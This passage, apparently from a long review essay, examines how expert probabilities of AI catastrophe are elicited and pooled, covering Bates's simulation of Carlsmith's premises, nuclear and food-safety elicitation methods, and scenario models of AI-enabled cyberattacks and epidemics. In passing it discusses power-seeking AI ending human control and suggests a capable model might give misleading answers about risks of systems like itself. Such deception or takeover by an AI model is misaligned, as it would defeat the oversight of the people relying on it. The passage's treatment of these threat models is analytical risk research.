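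| Take the ordinary mean for each premise, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the simulated products | 9.6% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the simulated products | 1.6% |

The 9.7% and the 9.6% are close because the simulation draws each answer independently, so its mean has to be close to the product of the ordinary means. Running it 5,000 times shows the spread of the results but doesn't improve the estimate of the probability.

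### Do the simulated worlds exist?

Mixing answers from different people assumes that each person's views of the premises are unrelated. One reader of the essay imagined two experts, one who gives each of the six premises 10% and another who gives each 99%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a simulation instead picks between the experts at random for each premise, 62 of the 64 possible combinations match neither expert, and the mean falls to 2.6%.

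Bates acknowledges in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle" when premises are correlated. In reply to the reader, Bates reported more correlation in the survey than chance would produce, mostly involving the premise about alignment, but still judged independence a reasonable assumption. A version with only four premises also gave a similar geometric mean.

Another reader suggested a more direct test: keeping each respondent's answers together. This raised the ordinary mean from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates didn't consider an error of this size fatal, because the estimates spanned orders of magnitude. But the change in the ordinary mean suggests that mixing different people's answers had reduced the average risk implied by their answers by almost half.

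The headline figure also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. At a reader's request, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each premise, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

A deeper problem is that disagreement between people differs from one person's uncertainty. Suppose one respondent is sure that survival depends on something like a fair coin toss. Another thinks that alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and can't tell which. Both answer 50%, so their answers don't show that only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds. The simulation instead derives these worlds from differences between respondents. Bates calls the step from a survey to a distribution of risks the weakest part of the argument, but expects that careful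 expert reviews would produce the same pattern. They might, but the pattern would still show only how much the reviewers disagreed.

When a reader objected that a probability of a probability reduces to a single number, Bates replied with an example. A buyer believes a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder explains that houses wired by an electrician named Smith have a 50% chance and all others about 1%. The buyer should find out whether Smith did the wiring, because that determines whether to sell the house or stop worrying.

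This is a good defence of studying the spread, but it doesn't justify using a lower number. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. If an insurer can't find out which houses those are, it should charge for a 10% risk, even though the typical house has a risk of 1%. The spread is useful to the buyer because somebody can check the wiring. For AI, a funder would need a similar fact that research could uncover, such as whether training reliably removes tendencies to seek power.

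### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

Even without a simulation, anyone who surveys several experts has to choose how to combine their answers. The ordinary mean fits a case where one expert has the right model and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for this reason, and also because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events have to add up. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The mean is one third for each event, while the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An analyst can rescale the numbers to reach 100%, but then the combined probability of one event depends on whether the survey also asked about the others.

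Supporters of the geometric mean care more about the information extreme forecasts can contribute. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. If the second expert says 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls to about 0.3%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the second expert has strong evidence and a weakness if the expert was careless.

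A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which the ordinary mean fails. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look like a bargain. In another example from the same discussion, the numbers are nearly the same, but the outlier has better evidence. Ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate tiny odds from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. An analyst can't tell these two cases apart from the numbers alone.

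The twelve overall estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show how much this matters for AI. Their mean is about 17%, their median just under 3%, and their geometric mean of odds 1.3%. Leaving out Thorstad, the most sceptical reviewer, would raise the mean only to 18%, but the geometric mean to 3.4%. The mean depends heavily on two reviewers, Soares and Kokotajlo, who account for about 70% of it. The median would stay the same even if the five most worried reviewers all became certain of doom.

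The geometric mean has done slightly better on questions with known answers. For 847 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). Some of this advantage may exist because the forecasters were underconfident and the geometric mean usually gives more extreme results. Few such questions involve a disagreement as wide as that between 65% and 0.00002%.

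Sometimes no average of experts' probabilities is right. Suppose two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so the combined evidence divides them by nine, which gives 10%. If they had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. To pool their estimates properly, an analyst needs to know where the experts started and how much of their evidence they share.

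Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments and drawn different conclusions, so their disagreement is more like a choice between rival models than a collection of independent evidence. This favours estimating the probability as the arithmetic mean of their answers, provided the analyst has good reason to trust the panellists equally.

### Pool the premises or the products?

The order of work matters too, as it did for the medians of Ana, Boris and Chloe. An analyst can pool each premise and then multiply, or multiply each person's answers and then pool the products. Suppose Ines, whose three premises multiplied to 12%, joins a panel with two colleagues:

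| Expert | First premise | Second premise | Third premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 90% | 90% | 80% | 64.8% |
| Ines | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Petra | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

A second panel also has three experts, but each doubts a different premise, giving it 10% and the other two 90%. Each expert's product is therefore 8.1%.

| Pooling rule | Ines's panel, premises first | Ines's panel, products first | Second panel, premises first | Second panel, products first |
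|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.8% | 25.6% | 25.4% | 8.1% |
| Median | 12% | 12% | 72.9% | 8.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 5.9% | 30.8% | 8.1% |

In the second panel, everyone agrees on 8.1%, but pooling the estimates for each premise before multiplying them gives three to nine times as much. For the superforecasters, multiplying gave a lower figure instead. After their discussion, their median estimates for the premises multiplied to 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%.

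In Ines's panel, the mean is more than twice as high when the analyst multiplies each person's answers before averaging across people. The gap again comes from a failure to update, here about how much to trust each expert. If the first premise is true, Omar, who gave it 90%, deserves more trust than Petra, who gave it 20%. The analyst should therefore weight their answers to the second premise by 90 and 20, with 60 for Ines, which raises the pooled answer from 50% to 66%. For the third premise, each weight is the product of that person's first two answers, and the pooled answer rises from 42% to 68%. Multiplying the average for the first premise, 56.7%, by 66% and 68% gives 25.6%, exactly the mean of the three people's products.

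Pooling the answers to each premise first makes more sense when each expert knows about a different premise, for example when an engineer judges how soon a system will exist and a security specialist judges whether it could take over. Even then, the specialist has to know what kind of system the engineer has in mind. An organiser could also weight people by their accuracy on test questions, as some studies of nuclear safety do. If the organiser publishes only the average answer to each premise, readers can't multiply each expert's answers together or check whether the same people were optimistic throughout.

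## Expert elicitation in nuclear safety and other established fields

Structured expert elicitation uses formal procedures to get probabilities from experts and combine them. One technique is to weight experts by their answers to test questions. Regulators use elicitation when they have to decide before better data arrive. Reactor safety is a typical case. Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to estimate a plant's risk by counting past accidents, but regulators still have to decide whether the plant is safe enough to run.

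### Dividing a reactor accident

In *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. Its analysts combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree, like the car one shown to the mechanics, covers the ways a single safeguard can fail.

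The table follows a single path through an event tree, with made-up numbers:

| Event | Chance, given the earlier events | How often the path gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | – | Once in 20 years |
| Both emergency generators fail | 0.1% | Once in 20,000 years |
| Staff can't restore power in time, and the core melts | 10% | Once in 200,000 years |
| The containment building fails | 10% | Once in 2 million years |

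The 0.1% would come from a fault tree. Suppose each generator fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. Contaminated fuel might disable both in another 0.06% of cases, which brings the total to 0.1%. An analyst who forgot about the fuel would get 0.04%, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

The path's probability is a product of conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's estimate. But reactor analysts add up the results of many paths, starting from broken pipes, fires and other mishaps, so their total depends much less on any one sequence of events. They also have records for the early events, since plants log power cuts and test their generators, but they have very little data on what a containment building does after a core melts.

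The NRC put such questions to panels of specialists. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* explains that the panels covered the issues likely to contribute most to the risk. For example, *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) records what one panel thought would happen inside the reactor vessel during an accident. On some other important issues, the NRC's project staff acted as the panel.

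The specialists received training in probability, prepared their own analyses and discussed them, and then gave their judgements in separate interviews. They could break an issue into smaller questions, in which case the staff combined each specialist's answers before averaging across the panel with equal weights. Ines's panel showed why combining before averaging is safer when everyone has answered every part.

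Finally, a computer drew a value for each uncertain issue, worked through the trees and repeated the process many times to produce a range of risk estimates for each plant. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had lacked a comprehensive uncertainty analysis of this kind. Bates simulated AI risk in much the same way, but many of the NRC's values were physical quantities, such as the pressure at which a containment building fails.

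### Asking the question properly

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sets out a full procedure in its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). One group defines the problem and reviews existing evidence. A second group chooses the exact question, the experts and the method. A third group runs the elicitation and writes it up.

Organisers take the most care over how they frame the question. EFSA gives the example of a new bacterium in imported food. The risk model needs a growth rate, but inspectors and traders think in levels of contamination, so the organisers ask them to imagine a consignment that crosses the border with 100 units of bacteria per gram and estimate the level when it reaches the consumer. Dividing that estimate by 100 gives the rate. In a real assessment of pesticides, *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic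 acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*, experts agreed on a definition of "perfect information" before judging how much an estimate would change if they had it. A similar discussion might have helped Garfinkel, who couldn't tell what a trillion dollars of AI damage was supposed to look like.

Organisers should also ask for numbers. When members of a US government science advisory committee put probabilities on words proposed for cancer guidelines, the lowest probability that counted as "likely" differed between members by four orders of magnitude (Morgan, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*).

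When experts give numerical estimates, their ranges are too narrow. Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations, asks for the extremes first and the best guess last, so that the best guess doesn't become an anchor. In his example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan also likes to bring a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result, but more often the expert knows it and has a reason for discounting it, which goes into the record.

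After the interview, the elicitor checks what the answers imply. If an expert gives a 25% chance that a quantity is below 2 and a 50% chance that it is below 5, any curve through those points also gives a chance that it is below 3. The expert should see that number and be able to object to it. EFSA wants the final report to include the reasoning and each expert's judgements without names.

These habits are sensible, but few have strong experimental support. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of evidence behind the recommendations on almost every choice an organiser makes. EFSA admits it had to rely on the judgement of experienced elicitors.

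### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. It works like this:

1. The organiser finds about ten test questions from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers or will learn them soon, and the experts don't know them.
2. For every test question and every real question, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
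3. The organiser calculates a calibration score and an information score. The information score is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The product of the two scores is the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.
5. The organiser averages the experts' probability distributions for the real questions, using these weights.

The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the real one by chance. On average, nine true answers in ten should fall between an expert's lowest and highest values. If all ten true answers fall within Lena's ranges, with five on either side of her middle values, she scores about 0.55. If six fall outside Marco's ranges, three at each end, and the other four are split evenly around his middle values, he scores about 0.002. Even if his narrower ranges give him twice her information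 score, her weight is about 150 times his.

With only ten questions, luck matters a lot. If two of Marco's six misses had fallen inside his ranges, one on each side of the middle, his calibration score would have been about 0.10, more than fifty times his actual score.

There is a good case for testing experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 professional studies that had used the classical model and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they compared performance weights with equal weights in those studies and found that performance weights did better in all but one. That comparison favors performance weights too much, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result.

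A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the questions and judge them on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure combining accuracy and informativeness. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand. Performance weighting won because it gave narrower ranges, although equal weighting was more accurate on the held-back questions. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, on the chance that invasive fish will settle in Lake Erie, also found that performance weighting lost some of its advantage on held-back questions but stayed ahead.

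The evidence base keeps growing, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies with 516 experts. But Cooke devised the method and co-wrote most of these evaluations. The held-back questions are also still test questions, so results on them can show that experts who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others. It is usually unknown whether that skill carries over to the question the regulator cares about.

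Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that test questions are a good basis for weighting experts. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some of their reservations but rejects their claim that policymakers need a single representation of an uncertain quantity. He generally prefers to show the whole range of expert opinion, because when experts have different theories of how something works, a combined answer may represent nobody's view. For instance, the mean of Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's overall probabilities is about 33%, which both would reject.

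### Letting experts talk

The Sheffield method, or SHELF, aims for an answer that the group agrees on. Experts meet in a workshop, review the evidence and privately write down their own judgements. Each starts with the lowest and highest plausible values, then gives a median, and then divides each half again to get the quartiles. A facilitator shows everyone's distributions and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then agrees on one distribution, which is meant to be what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion, so nobody has to give up their own opinion. The method depends heavily on a facilitator who can stop the most senior or talkative person from deciding the outcome.

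Delphi avoids that problem by keeping the experts apart. The organisers test a draft questionnaire on a few people, send it to the panel and summarise the answers and reasons without names. The panel members read the summary and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. They can change their minds without losing face, but they may also move towards the middle of the group's answers just because they have seen the summary.

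The IDEA protocol, which like Delphi has recently reached AI forecasting, combines private answers with open discussion:

1. Investigate. Each expert researches the question and answers it alone.
2. Discuss. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the experts compare evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question.
3. Estimate. Each expert answers again in private.
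4. Aggregate. The organiser averages the second answers, with equal or performance-based weights.

The experts don't have to agree, so somebody with an unusual view can keep it.

When experts estimate a quantity under IDEA, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then say how likely the truth is to lie between the first two. People asked directly for a 90% range usually make it too narrow. If an expert answers 100 to 300, with a best guess of 200 and 60% confidence, the analyst can stretch this to a 90% range of 50 to 350. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the format on epidemiologists and ecologists in 2010. About 68% of the true values fell inside ranges that should have held 80%, so the experts were still overconfident, though less so than in earlier studies. When experts estimate the probability of an event, they give only a lowest, a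 highest and a best probability.

An early version of IDEA competed in the forecasting tournament that made superforecasters famous. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* repeats a report that it did well, but notes that nobody had released the data. Hanea, McBride and colleagues say in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that specialists agree on using structured groups of experts but still disagree about how to question the experts and combine their answers. EFSA's courses, which Sahlin (2024) describes in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, teach the Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke methods, along with a quicker, semi-formal one.

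### How finely to split

None of these protocols specifies how many parts a question should be split into. EFSA advises splitting a question when different people know about different parts of it. Suppose a regulator needs the total weight of infected meat entering the food chain, which equals the number of infected animals multiplied by the average weight of infected meat from each. If slaughterhouses know the number of animals and vets know the average weight, the regulator should ask for them separately. If the only evidence comes from food inspectors who see the meat, it may be better to ask for the total weight directly.

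Morgan applies the same principle to the trip to the airport, splitting it into the walk to the car, the drive, and the walk from the car to the gate. His colleague has done each of these many times. Morgan's 2014 review, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, treats relevant expertise as something to establish before any elicitation. If nobody can make informed predictions about a part, separating it from the rest won't change that.

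*Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* describes an EFSA assessment in which toxicologists judged all the uncertainties about toxicity together and exposure specialists judged all those about exposure. A computer then combined the two sets of judgements. The assessors chose this middle level because they thought a separate distribution for every source of uncertainty would be less practical. They thought a single overall judgement would be less reliable, because each expert would have had to judge a subject outside their speciality. The same reasoning would support splitting AI risk between, say, people who train AI systems and people who study how institutions respond to disasters.

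EFSA also has a rule for choosing which parts of a question get a full elicitation. The organisers first give every part a rough value and a margin of error, then move one part at a time to each end of its margin. The parts that change the result most get the full elicitation. Suppose Ines is unsure of her first two premises by 10 percentage points either way, and of the third by 30. Moving the first across its margin changes her product by 4 points, from 10% to 14%, and moving the second changes it by about 5. Moving the third changes it by 18 points, from 3% to 21%, so an interviewer should spend most of the time on the third premise, whether power-seeking systems could end human control.

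EFSA's methods also cover arguments like Carlsmith's. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) include calculations for arguments made up of a series or network of yes/no questions. They warn that dependencies between the parts can greatly affect the result. If assessors can't put a number on some uncertainty, they have to state what they assumed about it and report the result as conditional on that assumption. By this standard, anyone reporting Carlsmith's 5% should always state that it covers only one kind of catastrophe.

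### What AI risk lacks

Reactor analysts can look up how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and they can study the handful of core meltdowns that have occurred. AI developers can measure how often a system misbehaves in tests, which bears on Carlsmith's third premise, but that rate may change once the system is more capable or can tell that it is being tested. There is also no record of how often misaligned systems that have caused great damage go on to disempower humanity.

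Reactor specialists also largely agree on the structure of an accident. They may argue about when a containment building would crack, but they agree that fuel melts without cooling. AI researchers disagree about the structure itself. Carlsmith and Soares, for example, disagreed about whether catastrophe or survival has more requirements. EFSA warns that experts who don't accept a model may refuse to take part or give answers that don't fit its definitions. Similarly, some of Carlsmith's reviewers merged premises or interpreted them in their own way.

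Elicitors can handle such disagreement in two ways. They can put the rival theories into the tree, as in work by John Evans and colleagues, described by Morgan, on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. Experts in that work first judged how likely each biological explanation was to be right. An AI expert could likewise first judge how likely the hard and easy worlds are. Elicitors can also let experts build their own trees. The decision analyst von Winterfeldt describes a study of how likely people are to accidentally dig or drill into a nuclear waste site within the next 10,000 years. The organisers chose 16 experts from 126 nominations, including sociologists, risk analysts and science fiction writers, and put them in four teams. The teams used very different approaches, including scenarios, event trees and influence diagrams. Each structure fits the experts who use it, but nobody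 can compare the teams' answers premise by premise.

That waste site also resembles AI risk in that forecasts about both depend on what people and institutions will do. Morgan cautions that the further a question moves from well-tested science towards human behaviour, the more one should ask whether anyone can predict the answer. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises depend on how governments and companies react to frightening failures, so this caution applies more to them than to a question about the cost of training AI systems.

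Finally, the classical model needs test questions close to the real ones. The best candidates for AI risk are short-term questions about AI progress, such as those that have resolved since the 2022 tournament. They test knowledge of how fast AI improves, which is only part of what someone needs to judge whether AI will cause extinction. Since accuracy on them was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, giving somewhat more weight to the accurate forecasters would barely change the average estimate. Cooke's weights can be far more unequal, so two or three people might receive most of the weight, and the result would then depend on whether they happened to be worried about AI.

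## Stepwise and scenario-based estimates of AI risk since 2025

Since 2025, several research teams have adapted these methods to AI. They asked experts about the steps of a particular attack, the risk if AI gains a certain ability or improves quickly, or many separate dangers, rather than asking for one overall probability. Most of the questions concern harms far smaller than extinction, often within a few years. That makes the answers easier to check, but none of them is a probability of existential catastrophe.

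### Following one kind of attack

A reactor analyst follows an accident from a power cut to a release of radiation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do something similar for people who use AI to cause harm. They choose one combination of attacker, target and method, and calculate its expected harm per year:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

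Suppose the attackers are criminals who break into small companies' computers and demand money. The numbers here are made up:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The damage triples, although none of the four numbers rises by more than 60%.

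The analysts estimate the chance of success by multiplying the conditional probabilities of completing each necessary step, because an attempt fails if the criminals fail at any one of them. If the criminals have several ways to complete a step, the analysts combine the alternatives as in a disjunctive model.

The analysts first use crime statistics and incident reports to estimate every number for a world without AI. Then they show experts a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI systems. The experts imagine a system that solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at harder ones, and they estimate what each number would be if the criminals had full access to it. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. These estimates link benchmark results to risk, so when a better AI system comes out, an analyst can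 look up the new estimate without questioning the experts again.

This works only if the test is a good guide to how useful the system is to criminals. The team's two benchmarks consist of hacking problems, but the team also used them for steps the benchmarks don't test, such as deceiving a company's staff.

According to Murray and colleagues, dividing an attack into small steps makes each step easier to match to a test and shows where better defences would help most. But an expert who estimates a broad step, such as getting into a company's network, can draw on knowledge of how often attackers manage it by any route. A list of smaller steps will miss some routes, and experts may imagine different ones and so give inconsistent answers. The team therefore stops dividing when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers do it. This rule can't be applied to Carlsmith's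 later premises, because there are no data on them at any level of detail.

The team also tested whether a reviewer would notice false probabilities. It took twelve probabilities for an attack without AI, falsified three of them along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to the three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and a familiar kind of crime, for which experience is a good guide.

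### Fifty estimates from each expert

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on a single scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, then discuss the 50 estimates with the group and make them again under the IDEA protocol.

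The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while these quantities have no such limit.

The detailed answers exposed mistakes that a single total would have hidden. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for a world without AI and gave an estimate about a third of that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. Some experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they allowed for the chance that the group was right, but others hardly widened theirs.

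The team calculated the total damage separately for each expert before combining the results. This avoided mixing different experts' answers, which had lowered the average in Bates's simulation. But the team asked the experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, without mentioning earlier steps. It argues that this is enough because the attack fails if any step fails.

That holds if completing one step proves that the attackers completed all the earlier ones. If it doesn't, an expert who considers only the previous step misses some of the evidence. In the earlier example of hard and easy worlds, that expert would give 50% for the first stage and 82% for each of the other five. The product is 19%, while the correct answer is 27%.

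To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the ransom scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the total is the product of these estimates, the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the damage was in some cases more than ten times the model's. Close agreement about the steps of an attack is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the total.

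In the model's estimates, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, while the estimated damage fell in the other two. The model's answers for those two suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than the original ones, which had allowed for a small chance of very large losses. Leaving out that chance lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the model expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

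They calculated the total damage from the experts' answers and don't report asking the nine experts to estimate it directly. The exercise therefore can't show whether multiplying gave a higher or lower total than the experts' direct estimates would have.

### Limits of scenario models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop in which 22 experts discussed models of this kind. Malcolm Murray, who led the work on cyberattacks, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a developer's account of the method's weaknesses.

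Analysts can model only a small share of the ways AI could cause harm, so their estimates are better read as minimums. A minimum can help a company decide which defence to pay for, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release. Murray's team also assumed, for simplicity, that a step in a scenario never succeeds by a route missing from the model. The team gave no figure for the total risk from AI.

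Most models also treat their inputs as unrelated, but an AI system that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at others too, and easier attacks should attract more criminals. As with correlated premises, ignoring these links makes the average result too low. Modelling every link quickly becomes impractical, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and the experts would have to judge each one.

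The models also don't account for how defenders respond to attacks or how attackers change their methods. A more detailed model could include both, but many participants doubted that the available data justified more detail. When the inputs are poor, extra steps can make a result look more accurate than it is.

Because nobody can check a risk model's results against real catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model with controlled trials, such as measuring how much AI helps beginners with one step. They also recommend building several models on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the damage but rank the same defence as preventing the most damage, a government could still act on that ranking. The shared ranking would be less reassuring if both models relied on the same mistaken assumption or took their numbers from the same few experts.

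Using language models in place of experts may add another shared error. The models' answers reflect their training data, and a capable model might give misleading answers about the risks of systems like itself.

Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend to loss of control, the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith considered. But that risk has no past cases, no agreed structure, and no non-AI baseline from which to start an estimate.

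### Epidemics, capabilities and safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute then asked how their answers would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under different safeguards. It didn't divide an attack into steps.

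| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would require developers of the most advanced models to keep them closed and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. A government that doubts the exact probabilities can still use such an estimate, because it is about specific policies the government could adopt.

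The institute asked the same people for an overall estimate of the epidemic and for estimates under each assumption, so their answers can be checked against each other. The overall estimate should be the same kind of weighted average that Herrington's tree calculates, a rule called the law of total probability:

P(epidemic) = P(match) × P(epidemic | match) + P(no match) × P(epidemic | no match)

"Match" means that AI equals the virologists on the test by early 2026, the date in the question. An expert who gave both medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, would have to put the chance of a match at 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

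Most participants expected the match only after 2030. But the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. Taken literally, the expert's estimate should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

The expert might reasonably choose another number. If AI passed the test years earlier than expected, the test may be easier than it looked, or less closely related to the ability to cause an epidemic, in which case 1.5% would be too high. But the early result might mean that AI is improving faster in general, which would be a reason for more concern about 2028.

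The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of Active Site's randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

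The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together, but the forecasters had seen both the trial and each other's forecasts, so it isn't clear which caused the change. They predicted that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

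The original study found little difference between the experts' and the generalists' median answers, whereas the 2022 tournament found a larger difference on extinction. The confidence intervals in the summary show how precisely the study estimated the medians, not how much individuals disagreed.

### Slow and rapid progress

Since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Respondents answered for a world in which AI has improved slowly by 2030 and is still only a capable assistant, and for one in which it has improved so rapidly that it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

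| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. Neither the 2% nor the 10% is an overall estimate for 2100, and the institute's summary of the wave doesn't give one. To calculate it, one would need the probability of each scenario and the risk under moderate progress, the panel's third scenario:

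P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe | moderate) + P(rapid) × 10%

Suppose the risk under moderate progress is 5%. Three people who accept all these conditional estimates but disagree about the speed of progress would then arrive at different totals:

| Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Overall probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.7% |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 5.1% |
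| 10%, 30%, 60% | 7.7% |

Anyone who accepts the median expert's estimate of the risk at each speed of AI progress must have an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, however sure they are about the speed. Someone whose overall estimate is 0.1% or 50% must disagree with the median expert about how dangerous AI would be at a given speed, and a debate about when powerful AI will arrive can't settle that disagreement.

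Speed alone also may not explain the fivefold difference between 2% and 10%. An expert might think that progress will be rapid mainly if governments leave AI companies alone, and that weak regulation is dangerous in itself. In that case, slowing AI down would reduce the risk by less than a factor of five.

The experts' answers about other causes suggest that most of the difference comes from AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, and the median share due to AI is 67%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes. If progress is slow, the share due to AI is about 30%, so a 2% risk from AI would imply a total of about 7%, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes. This calculation is only approximate because it combines medians.

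In their written answers, experts disagreed about what counts as a risk from AI. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming part of almost every route to catastrophe. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were serious enough on their own. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith made a similar argument about warning shots when he estimated his fourth premise.

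In the panel's first three waves, the experts' professions explained little of their disagreement. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

### The panel's disputed 23%

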